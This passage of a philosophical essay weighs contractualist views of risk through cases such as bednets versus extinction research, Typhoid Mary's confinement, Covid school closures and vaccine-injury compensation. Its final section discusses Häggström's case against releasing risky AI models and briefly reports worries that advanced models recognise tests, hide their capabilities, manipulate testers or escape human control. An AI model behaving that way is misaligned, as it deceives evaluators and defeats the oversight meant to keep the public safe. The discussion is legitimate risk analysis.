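Curran takes up a similar objection in a companion chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A city of ten million people lies below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can either remove the danger with an expensive engineering project or pay to treat Donald, a dying patient in a faraway city. The project would save 5,000 lives on average. Yet Donald's complaint is about 2,000 times as strong as any resident's, so it seems contractualists must save him. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

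One of her replies is to assess a whole programme of disaster prevention rather than each project separately. If a government protects 1,000 such cities from independent eruptions, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the volcanoes would have erupted. With 6,000 cities the chance is 95%, and an ex post contractualist can then say that the programme will almost certainly save people from death. The same argument wouldn't help Arthur much, because it would take about six million independent projects like his to reach 95%.

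Curran acknowledges two problems with this reply. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but Donald's complaint still outweighs complaints discounted by 30% unless contractualists allow some aggregation. Second, a useless project could become justifiable if it were made part of a successful programme. The case of the airline whose flights cross many villages raised the same difficulty, since the answer depends on which actions the government groups together.

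Her other reply is about why a project will probably save nobody. An evacuation plan works if the volcano erupts, and if it stays in place long enough it will probably be needed. We don't know whether most attempts to influence the far future would work even if the danger were real, and waiting longer doesn't help. This is a good reason to be sceptical of many longtermist projects, but it doesn't fit Arthur's choice very well, because his research would prevent half of all such disasters. Like the evacuation plan, his research will probably save nobody because the disaster is unlikely to happen.

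### Whether a tiny risk of death can count

Francis cites Curran's argument and accepts that the usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the few who face certain death, but takes this as a reason to look for a better view. On the alternative described in the previous section, even a tiny risk of death can be weighed against certain death. The citizens' complaints therefore add up to 50 deaths against the patients' ten, and Arthur should fund the research.

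Curran's treatment of shared risk depends on the ex post view, which Francis argues against. Suppose 99 million people each have to take one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. There is a 99% chance that somebody will die, so on the ex post view the broken fingers don't count. Now suppose only Bill has a ticket. His risk of death is one in 100 million, about a tenth of the risk that an average car trip in the United States will kill someone, and it would plainly be acceptable to prevent the broken fingers instead. But Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries. Francis objects that, on the ex post view, whether a broken finger counts against Bill's risk depends on how many other people hold tickets.

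Curran's two versions of Arthur's choice seem open to the same objection. Each citizen faces the same risk whether it is independent or shared, but Curran thinks the citizens have strong claims only when the risk is independent. An ex ante theorist could avoid the inconsistency by treating their claims as weak in both versions. Francis rejects that solution because the ex ante view neglects statistical lives.

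Curran considers a proposal that resembles Francis's view. Arthur could first decide which complaints count by looking only at the harm, which is death on both sides, and then discount those complaints for probability. The citizens' complaints would then count and win. Curran replies that this would make contractualism far too cautious. If a new flight path imposes a tiny risk of death on the only inhabitant of an island, the passengers' convenience would not count against that risk, and nobody could use the route. This is a good objection to the proposal as she states it. But on Francis's view, the islander's tiny risk would count against certain death without preventing the passengers' convenience from counting too.

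Frick's defenders could instead say that the citizens' total loss overrides the patients' claims for reasons outside contractualism. Francis replies that those reasons need limits too, because otherwise enough headaches would override a death. If someone finds limits that give the right answers about both headaches and statistical deaths, Francis sees no need for the contractualist part of the theory.

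Francis's view, like a threshold measured in expected deaths, seems to have no lower limit on probability. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one in 700 million would save about eleven living people on average, so on this view it would outweigh treating the ten patients. Nobody can measure such a small effect. Arthur would have to let ten people die because of an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

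### Bednets and living people

Curran's argument has been influential among people who give to charity. *If contractualism, then AMF*, written by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator for Rethink Priorities, draws a practical conclusion from the ex ante version of the argument. Rethink Priorities researches how to do the most good, and AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets.

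Their argument has three steps. First, contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of trivial ones. Second, they should prefer large reductions in a few people's risk of death to tiny reductions in many people's risk. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 others each have a 1% chance, we should help Amy, even though helping the others would save two lives on average and helping her only half a life. Third, bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than efforts to prevent human extinction reduce anyone's.

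Unlike Curran, Fischer and his collaborator discount the claims of future people because each particular person is so unlikely to exist. A man produces about two trillion sperm in his life and a woman has some 350,000 eggs, so one couple could conceive any of about 700 quadrillion different children. A commenter on *If contractualism, then AMF* raised an example of Derek Parfit's in which this discounting seems mistaken. Someone leaves broken glass in the woods, and a child steps on it 20 years later. When the glass was left, any particular future child had almost no chance of being hurt by it, but somebody plainly should have buried it. Fischer answered that leaving it there would be callous, and that the future child's claim is outweighed only when burying the glass would mean neglecting someone's urgent needs today. That answer seems to give up the idea that the child's own claim explains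 why leaving the glass was wrong.

People alive now don't raise this problem, and they would also die in a catastrophe. Fischer and his collaborator concede that if the risk of extinction from AI is high enough, and a donor can reduce it enough, preventing extinction "clearly beats" helping the global poor even on a contractualist view. They doubt that most people should believe that both conditions hold. Estimates of the risk vary widely, and people often assume that a major effort might lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000.

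A commenter compared the benefits numerically. Where AMF works, malaria kills fewer than 0.3% of people a year, and a net lasts about two years, so a net can lower an average person's risk of death by at most 0.6 percentage points, 60 times the reduction from an effort that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. But if $100 million a year could reduce the risk from AI by more than one percentage point, the people who would otherwise have received nets might gain more from the AI work. The exception would be people with weak immune systems. If 30% of them catch malaria in a year and half of those die, nets could lower their risk by as much as 15 percentage points, and few people working on AI risk think $100 million a year could reduce that risk by a similar amount.

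Fischer agreed that these probabilities decide the matter and said he was pessimistic about reducing AI risk. The result also depends on what counts as one decision. A single gift of $100,000 might nearly remove one vulnerable person's risk of malaria but would hardly affect the risk of extinction. A thousand such gifts considered together might noticeably lower everyone's risk of extinction. Donors who assess each gift separately could therefore choose bednets every time and collectively regret it.

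Other commenters doubted that contractualism supports AMF. One imagined Mary, who has a rare fatal disease that would cost $1 billion to cure. If 330 million Americans paid about $3 each, nobody's loss would be comparable to her death, so contractualism seems to require them to pay. But $3 is also roughly the price of a bednet, and each person who gets a net avoids only a small risk of death. Under contractualism, the money would therefore go to curing Mary instead of buying 330 million nets that might save tens or hundreds of thousands of lives.

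This is a serious problem for the claim in the post's title. A bednet that lowers someone's risk of death by 0.6 percentage points gives that person a claim less than 1% as strong as one of Arthur's patients has. If the argument rules out research into catastrophic risk, it also seems to rule out AMF whenever a donor could save an identified patient instead. Fischer suggested that contractualists could allow many smaller risks of death to count together against a larger one, or could compare only the projects that a donor is seriously considering. The first suggestion weakens the case against reducing catastrophic risk, because contractualists would then have to explain why a risk of 0.6% counts and a much smaller one doesn't.

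Fischer mainly aimed to establish the conditional in the title, not to defend contractualism. He thinks every moral theory has some terrible implications, and that donors who find contractualism at all plausible shouldn't put all their donations into preventing extinction. Scanlon, the founder of contractualism, now writes in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability may well have been a mistake.

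### Treating HIV or preventing it

Health programmes have to make similar choices between patients and people at risk. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, gives a small example with the same structure as Żuradzki's case of Alice. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs five doses of a medicine. Those doses could instead vaccinate five healthy people, exactly one of whom will otherwise get the disease. Like Alice, Bernard has the strongest complaint only on the ex ante view.

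Philosophers have argued about the same choice in HIV policy, where prevention may save more lives than treatment for the same money. The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler hold that a statistical life counts as much as an identified one, so a health programme should not favour treatment merely because the people it saves can be identified. Frick disagrees and argues that identified patients have a special claim.

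Suppose a budget can either keep 100 patients alive or prevent 300 eventually fatal infections among a million people. Brock and Wikler would compare 300 lives with 100. Frick would compare individual complaints. Each patient faces certain death without treatment, while prevention lowers everyone else's risk by only 0.03 percentage points, so a patient's complaint is more than 3,000 times as strong. As with the trapped miner, Frick can still accept that a large enough loss of life overrides that complaint.

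Żuradzki finds no good argument for giving priority to identified people. The HIV case adds a consideration that his example of Alice leaves out. If the programme neglects prevention, 300 more people will become patients, each with the kind of claim that Frick thinks should come first. A programme that always puts current patients first could have more patients to treat every year. Treatment also makes patients less likely to infect others, so treatment and prevention conflict less in practice than the example suggests.

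### What people give to a child with a name

Some critics of Frick's position suspect that it treats a quirk of human sympathy, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, as a moral principle. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid students five dollars to complete a survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. In one experiment, students who saw a picture and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Students who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group received both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to reduce sympathy for Rokia. In another experiment, teaching students about the effect made them give less to an identified child without making them give more to statistical victims. Each experiment had fewer than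 200 participants.

Later evidence is much weaker. In *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification explains about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people help. The effect was clearer for a single child in poverty shown in a photograph. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments with 1,004 participants and found practically no effect. They also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones. Their participants made hypothetical donations, so the replication doesn't rule out an effect on real gifts.

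These results undermine the confident claim that people care far more about victims they can identify. They have less bearing on whether Frick is right. Unlike the statistics, Rokia's story had a face and a name and was about only one child. Frick's argument depends instead on the difference between one person who will certainly die and many people who each face a small risk. Someone could feel nothing special for Rokia and still think that Arthur owes more to a patient facing certain death than to a citizen facing a one-in-a-million risk.

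A strong effect wouldn't have settled the dispute either, because Frick could have cited it as evidence that his principle matches common moral judgement, and Brock and Wikler as evidence of a bias. It's also unclear why lessons about the effect reduced gifts to the identified child. The students may have corrected an excess of sympathy, or the lesson may have made them less generous. A more relevant experiment would describe everyone in the same words and vary only whether one person faces certain death or a hundred people each face a 1% risk.

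## Confining people to slow an epidemic

A donor who buys bednets instead of funding AI research withholds help from some people. Health authorities intrude more when they confine people in an epidemic, and those people have usually done nothing wrong. Isolation separates people who carry a disease from everyone else, quarantine separates people who may have caught it, and a lockdown restricts a whole population, most of whom are healthy. These measures take away liberty rather than life, so someone who accepts the German court's absolute limit on killing can still ask how much confinement a public risk justifies.

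### A healthy cook

Mary Mallon, an Irish immigrant, cooked for wealthy families in and around New York. In the summer of 1906, about three weeks after she started work at a house on Long Island, typhoid fever struck six of the eleven people living there. The landlord hired George Soper, an expert on epidemics, to find the cause. Soper identified eight families she had worked for in ten years. Typhoid had broken out in seven of them, with 26 cases and one death (Soper 1919, *Typhoid Mary*).

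Mallon felt perfectly well, and scientists had only recently learned that healthy people could spread the disease. She refused to give samples, so in March 1907 officials took her to hospital by force. Her stools contained large numbers of typhoid bacteria. The city held her for three years, mostly on North Brother Island in the East River.

Mallon's lawyers argued in court in 1909 that she had committed no crime and had never knowingly hurt anyone, that the city had given her no hearing, and that she was apparently serving a life sentence. The judge refused to release her. *The Budapest Congress* (1909), a set of news items in a Buffalo medical journal, reported that he sympathised with her but said the court must protect the community.

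A new health commissioner freed her the following year on condition that she stop working as a cook. *Typhoid Mary/Mary Mallon* (Cutter, 2020) reports that at least 25 people caught typhoid at a Manhattan maternity hospital in 1915 and two of them died. Mallon had been working there as a cook under a false name. The city sent her back to the island, where she died 23 years later.

### Mallon's two complaints

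Mallon's lawyers made non-comparative arguments. They argued that she was innocent, that she had not had a hearing, and that nobody had told her when she could leave. All of this would have been just as true if the city had locked up every carrier it could find.

Mallon also complained that the city had not confined other carriers. Prabhu (2021), in *The tragedy of Typhoid Mary*, quotes a 1909 letter to *Science* in which W. P. Mason, of the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, estimated that New York State had about 560 carriers. Since the state could not detain them all, he asked, "why single out and imprison one"? By the time Mallon died, the city knew of more than 400 healthy carriers and, by Cutter's account, had quarantined none of the others.

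A comparative complaint is weaker when the people being compared differ in relevant ways. Soper conceded that thousands of people who produced the same germs were free, but most of them didn't cook for strangers. Mallon also denied that she carried the disease. *Typhoid Control in an Era of Antimicrobial Resistance* notes that most carriers could stay in their communities if they agreed to precautions such as not preparing food. In 1907 the city could reasonably say that it was treating her differently because she would not cooperate.

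The city's treatment of Mallon after 1915 is harder to defend. Prabhu mentions a New York bakery owner who also broke a ban on working with food but was never sent to the island. PBS's *Typhoid Mary*, an essay on whether Mallon was a villain or a victim, adds that many other carriers who disobeyed the health department remained free while she was there. Neither source gives the number of people these carriers infected, so they may have been less dangerous than she was. But the city could no longer justify treating her differently on the basis of her disobedience alone.

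Soper thought that Mallon lost whatever rights she had as an innocent victim when she knowingly went back to cooking. Her return to cooking considerably weakens her non-comparative complaint, for much the same reason that the German court treated hijackers differently from their passengers. But it does not answer her complaint about the baker, who had also broken the rules, or show that 23 years of confinement was a reasonable response.

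By a rough calculation, those years may have prevented three or four deaths. Soper had traced 26 cases to her first ten years or so of work, which suggests about 60 over the next 23, and three of the 51 cases he had linked to her by 1919 were fatal. The real figures may be higher, since he could reconstruct only part of her career. Either way, the city might have prevented the same deaths by paying her not to cook. It had taken away her skilled trade without training her for another, and PBS points out that the laundry job she got in 1910 paid less and that there was no welfare system to support her.

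### Detention as a last resort

Modern courts have made it a legal test whether officials tried something milder first. In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Eie Enhorn, a Swedish man who learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had unknowingly infected a younger man. A county medical officer told him to inform sexual partners, use condoms, limit his drinking and keep his medical appointments. After he missed five appointments, a Swedish court ordered him into hospital in February 1995. The courts kept renewing the order for almost seven years. Enhorn ran away several times, once for two years, and was confined for about a year and a half in total.

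The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows states to detain people to stop infectious diseases from spreading. The European Court of Human Rights requires that the disease be dangerous to the public and that detention be a last resort, meaning the authorities have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. If either condition no longer holds, the state loses its basis for detaining the person.

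HIV clearly met the first condition. Sweden failed the second, because its government could not give an example of a milder measure it had considered after February 1995. The medical officer believed that Enhorn needed to see a psychiatrist, for instance, but had never included this in his instructions. The judges also found no evidence that Enhorn had infected anybody, or even had sex, during his long periods at large.

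They added that Sweden had failed to strike a fair balance between his liberty and the need to contain the virus. The requirement to strike such a balance is usually called proportionality, and it differs from the requirement to use the least restrictive means. Locking a man up for a year to stop him from passing on a cold would be far too much, even if no milder measure would work.

Enhorn won unanimously, but the presiding judge, Jean-Paul Costa, thought the Court should have specified which milder measures were available. He also found it contradictory that the Swedish authorities kept extending the order as if Enhorn were dangerous, yet apparently made little effort to find him.

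The World Health Organization applies a similar standard to drug-resistant tuberculosis. It accepts forced isolation only after all voluntary measures have failed, according to the Health and Human Rights Resource Guide's *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*.

The test protects a non-comparative claim. The judges did not ask how Sweden treated other people with HIV who missed appointments, and Enhorn would have had the same case if Sweden had isolated all of them. A state could also meet both conditions when it detains one man and still wrong him by not detaining an equally dangerous neighbour.

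The test would probably have allowed New York to hold Mallon briefly in 1907, since she had refused even to be examined. It would not have allowed the city to hold her for three years, because release on conditions was an obvious alternative that nobody tried until 1910. By 1915 conditional release had failed, with fatal results, but officials had still not offered her a decent living from work other than cooking.

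### Closing the schools

In the spring of 2020, governments put more than half the world's population under some form of lockdown to slow the spread of Covid-19. Later that year, people in Melbourne could not travel more than five kilometres from home and could exercise outdoors for only an hour a day. Authorities that lock down everyone avoid Mason's objection because they no longer single anybody out. They do this by restricting healthy people as well, like the government that detains all thousand people instead of three hundred.

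Stephen John and Emma Curran have defended lockdowns on contractualist grounds. In a pandemic, anyone might be infected and endanger others. If the state may restrict one such person, they argue, it may restrict them all, so a strict universal lockdown is the baseline and people have to agree on ways out of it. This argument might also make lockdown the baseline for every common cold, though John and Curran could reply that everyone would quickly agree to relax the rules. They still place the burden of proof on those who want fewer restrictions, whereas the court in Strasbourg placed it on the state.

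The same rules also burdened people very differently, and children were at the least risk from the virus. Levin and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Assessing the Age Specificity of Infection Fatality Rates for COVID-19* that the disease killed 0.002% of infected people aged 10, 4.6% of those aged 75 and 15% of those aged 85. An infected 85-year-old was therefore about 7,500 times as likely to die as an infected ten-year-old.

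Children nevertheless lost a good deal of schooling. In *Learning Loss Due to School Closures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Engzell, Frey and Verhagen examined test results from about 350,000 Dutch primary school pupils. After schools closed for eight weeks, pupils were about a fifth of a school year behind earlier year groups. That is roughly as long as the closure lasted, so the average child learned little or nothing at home. Losses were up to 60% larger among children whose parents had less education. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell later combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found an average loss of about 35% of a school year's learning. These comparisons can't completely separate the effects of closed schools from those of illness or a parent's lost job.

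A pupil whose school is closed could complain that the state owes her an education, whatever it provides to others. She has a separate, comparative complaint if bars reopen while her school stays shut, or if she falls behind while children with educated parents and quiet bedrooms keep learning.

The usual justification for closing schools was that it protected older people, and contractualists could disagree about whether this was enough. Suppose that closing schools lowers a 75-year-old's chance of infection by ten percentage points. Levin and colleagues' estimate implies that this lowers their risk of death by 0.46 percentage points. If death counts as 10 and losing the use of a leg as 2, as in the vaccine case, each 75-year-old's ex ante complaint against open schools is 0.046. A pupil who is certain to lose a third of a year's learning has a stronger complaint if her loss is at least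 a fortieth as bad as losing the use of a leg. That seems plausible, especially if the lost learning slightly reduces her earnings every year of her working life. The ex ante view could thus favour open schools without adding up different children's losses.

The ex post view favours closing schools, because some older people will almost certainly die if schools stay open and no child loses as much from a closure. The exception is if the pupils' losses are serious enough for partial aggregation. The answer can change within months. A closure that was a last resort in March 2020 was harder to justify once most older people could get a vaccine.

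### What money can put right

Compensation can answer some of these complaints. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a payment fully compensates someone for an act if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the act. If a waiter loses $1,000 in wages during a quarantine and the state pays him $1,000, he can no longer complain about the lost wages. If a million taxpayers share the cost, each pays a tenth of a cent, which also answers the comparative complaint that he alone is paying for protection that everybody enjoys.

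The money does not help if his complaint is about why officials chose him. Back pay would not have resolved such a complaint from Mallon, for example. Prabhu cites the historian Judith Walzer Leavitt, who thinks that Mallon's position as an unmarried, working-class Irish immigrant helped officials to see her as deviant and expendable.

Wolff, Venkatapuram and Hassoun, in *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk*, consider a rule that people may expose one another to danger as long as they compensate anyone who gets hurt. They reject it because no payment can make up for death or, arguably, grave injury, and because people who live in fear but never come to harm would get nothing. Their own proposal has four requirements. The benefits of a risk must exceed its costs, the authorities should look for volunteers or pay people fairly to accept it, the authorities must take special care to reduce it, and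 anyone who gets hurt must receive compensation. During the pandemic this would have meant extra pay, good protective equipment and early vaccination for the low-paid workers who kept serving people who stayed at home.

Lost schooling is harder to compensate for than lost wages but easier than death, and some catastrophes would leave nobody to compensate. A seven-year-old who missed learning to read can catch up with a tutor's help, which is more useful to her than cash. But nobody can give a seventeen-year-old another final year of school with her friends.

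Endörfer is more optimistic about payments made after an injury, such as the $500,000 for Jeb, the farmer hit by aircraft debris. He criticises ex ante contractualists for letting the airlines pay everyone 50 cents in advance instead.

They might try to avoid this by offering both payments. Endörfer answers that the airlines could then replace both with a dollar paid to everybody in advance. For each person, 50 cents plus a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 has an expected value of exactly a dollar, so nobody who cares only about expected value has a reason to object, even though Jeb would lose his arm and get only a dollar.

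Most people would rather be insured. Endörfer replies that a large enough sum in advance, perhaps $10,000, would persuade anyone with a normal dislike of risk to take the money instead. But paying $10,000 to ten million people costs $100 billion, while paying $500,000 to the ten or so who are injured costs $5 million. He thinks the difference need not matter to contractualists, who count only the burden on each payer. With 100 million payers, though, each would pay $1,000 instead of five cents, which is a good reason to object. This doesn't defend the ex ante view in every case, since a much smaller advance payment might be enough for most people, but it gives the view's defenders a better answer than he allows.

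### A tax on every dose

The United States has a vaccine-injury scheme much like the one Endörfer recommends for Jeb. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, people injured by routine childhood vaccines can claim from a public fund without proving that anyone was at fault. An official table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon the symptoms must begin. If a claimant's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can show another cause. Other claimants must prove that the vaccine caused their injury. Claimants generally have three years from the first symptom to apply, and minor, short-lived reactions do not qualify.

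The fund covers medical care and lost earnings. The Act also allowed up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and set the payment for a death at $250,000. It did not tie these sums to inflation, and they lost more than half their value over the next 35 years. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

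The tax spreads the cost of rare injuries over everyone who gets the vaccine, which addresses the comparative complaint that a few families bear the whole burden of protecting the rest. For a child who needs years of therapy, the fund may also repair much of the harm. But a child who dies is still worse off after the grieving parents receive $250,000. That payment is better understood as help for the parents and public recognition of the loss.

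When the harm is death, Endörfer relies instead on the argument that some risky activities save more lives than they take, as when ambulances run red lights. This argument also covers a vaccine that prevents more deaths than it causes, whether or not anyone receives compensation.

### A price for doing harm

Critics of compensation worry that it lets the powerful buy permission to hurt people. Peter Railton, an American philosopher, warned that it could become "a toll one must pay in order to get on with it". Endörfer takes this worry seriously and imagines someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and pays in full for any injury. This is plainly wrong even if the stranger ends up no worse off, because people have reason to reject such treatment regardless of how it affects their welfare. He says the same about conduct that stigmatises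 people, discriminates against them or threatens their autonomy.

Compensating people does not seem to make it acceptable to lock them up unnecessarily. A health department that had given Mary Mallon a generous salary and a house on the island where it confined her would still have wronged her by refusing a hearing. Officials therefore have to show that confinement is necessary and proportionate before they discuss payment, which can then compensate for the remaining losses.

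Enhorn's award is a different kind of compensation, because the judges granted it for a violation of his rights. He had asked for about €44,000 and received €12,000, or roughly €23 for each day in hospital. If a government treated that as the price of confining someone, it would pay little. Compensation for lost wages has a similar defect, since confining a cleaner costs less than confining a lawyer. A flat daily rate would give officials no financial reason to choose the cleaner.

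However, abolishing payment would hardly protect people better. A health department that has to replace the income of the people it confines has a financial reason to look for milder measures. People are also more likely to report an infection and stay at home if they can still pay the rent.

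## Releasing an AI model that puts everyone at a small risk

A health officer who confines a typhoid carrier burdens one person to protect everyone else. A company that releases a powerful AI model may instead expose everyone else to danger for the sake of its product, without singling anybody out. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström examined this choice in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.

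Häggström begins by imagining you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A drawbridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström sees three main differences between this and releasing GPT-5. Nobody knows the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Far more is at stake, including the good the model could do and the eight billion lives it could end if it escaped human control. The taxi driver also asks for permission, which the company does not. Häggström thinks all three differences give the company even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

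The difference in stakes is less one-sided when the risk is very small. A passenger with forty years left to live who accepts a 1% risk of death loses 146 days on average, which is far too much to give up for five minutes. At a risk of one in a million, the average loss is only 21 minutes, and a good AI model could easily be worth that to the people who use it. Häggström instead points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If everyone had forty years left, eight billion losses of 21 minutes would equal 8,000 losses of forty years. Ex ante contractualists would consider each person's loss of 21 minutes, while Francis would count the 8,000 deaths.

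### Setting a limit

Häggström doesn't treat the 8,000 deaths as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He would accept a chance of 10⁻³⁰ as plainly too small to matter, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a world war. If future generations are counted, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, a one-in-a-million risk comes to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström considers this an impractical detour, because the risk to people alive now is already reason enough to worry.

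Engineers and physicists have proposed numerical limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a physics paper from 2000, discusses an upper bound of one in 50 million on the chance that an experiment would destroy the world. An American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack is about the same, but with six billion people alive, this bound meant 120 expected deaths. The paper argues that expected deaths must be well below one for such a risk to count as negligible. With eight billion people, the risk would have to be much smaller than one in eight billion.

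AI developers rarely state limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the source of the aviation and nuclear figures, finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might add safeguards once a model can help with cyberattacks, without estimating how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the framework promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it.

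The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, did name a figure in his 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*. He defined a "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström reads this as a limit on the risk of AI development in general, and says Aaronson also hopes AI will save us from other dangers. But the definition covers only the risk someone would accept for one particular benefit, which no single release is likely to deliver. The figure is also high, since a 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths.

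Häggström won't give his own figure, beyond saying it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He concedes that others may dispute this estimate but thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

### After thirty-five releases

If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it seems equally acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and each new version of their rivals. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 34 releases is 0.98³⁴, or 50.3%, and the chance of surviving 35 is 49.3%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

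The strength of each person's complaint depends greatly on how many releases are assessed together. On the scale where death counts as 10, the ex ante complaint against one release is 0.2, and against all 35 it is about 5.1. An airline whose flights cross many villages raised a similar problem, but each flight endangered different villagers. Every AI release endangers the same people, so each person can add up their own risks, which even contractualists who reject aggregation allow.

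The risks from each release may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current training methods produce deadly models, and otherwise every model is safe. The first release would then carry the full 2% risk, and 34 more would add none. But surviving the first release is less reassuring if each new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

Better testing would help if the tests were reliable. Häggström doubts that they are, because no finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and a clever enough model could recognise a test and hide what it can do. A model good at manipulating people could also manipulate the staff who test it, he adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise warns that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

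He compares this uncertainty to the first nuclear test in 1945. Three physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and thought it very unlikely, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The Manhattan Project went ahead anyway. The people who gave the order did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have caught fire.

### When everyone has the same fate

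Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths could come from an independent risk, such as a rare drug reaction, or from a shared one, such as an AI model that might kill everybody at once.

| | Independent risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths among 8 billion people | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Almost certain result | Roughly 8,000 people die | Nobody dies |
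| Worst likely result | A few hundred more die | Everybody dies |
| Victims who fare worse than survivors | About 8,000 | None |

Feinberg's distinction has an implication here that neither he nor Häggström discusses. Someone killed by the independent risk can complain that she died for a product that other people still enjoy. Nobody can make this complaint about the shared risk, because it would leave no survivors. If a company could turn the independent risk into a shared one, it would remove the comparative complaint without making anyone safer.

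Some people may still have a comparative complaint about the benefits. A farmer who never uses a computer faces the same danger as the company's largest shareholder but gains much less. The shareholder would die in the catastrophe too, so this is less unfair than ordinary pollution, which often doesn't harm the people who profit from it.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) offer a reason to object more strongly to the independent risk. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other would give one boy full sight and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with each boy equally likely to be the one who gets full sight. The second medicine is in each boy's ex ante interest because its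 expected value for him is 0.825, compared with 0.8 for the first.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve still think Teresa should choose the first medicine. She cares especially about whoever ends up worst off, so she would choose it if she knew Bill would lose out from the second medicine, and also if she knew Adam would. Since she would make the same choice whatever she learned, she should make it now.

An independent risk to each of eight billion people can have the same structure. Suppose a company would not release its product if it had a list of the 8,000 people who would die. Even without the list, the company can be practically certain that it would contain thousands of names, so not having seen them is no excuse. If the risk were shared, so that either everyone or no one would die, the list would almost certainly be blank and the fully informed company would go ahead. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve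 accept that their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Their example is also about helping people, so applying it to a company that endangers them requires a further step.

The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call a planner catastrophe averse if, between options with the same expected number of deaths, the planner prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Such a planner would rather lose 200 people for certain than take a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. Standard cost-benefit analysis rates the two options equally. A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes tends to prefer the catastrophic risk, because everyone shares the same fate.

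Thomas Schelling defended that preference in the case of a family of four who have to fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. If they take separate planes, exactly one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that nobody does. Schelling thought they should fly together.

This doesn't carry over well to humanity. When a family dies, its friends and society remain, but extinction would leave nobody. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that losing 200 million Americans would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200, since it would destroy most of the country. That seems right, and it means the shared risk from an AI model could be the worse of the two, even though imposing it treats people more equally.

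Ordinary people don't seem to share Sunstein's view. In the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, respondents favoured the more catastrophic option in 13 and the less catastrophic one in three, and the other three were mixed. One explanation is that people hate to choose an option that is certain to kill someone. But most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and Sunstein worries that people neglect unlikely disasters.

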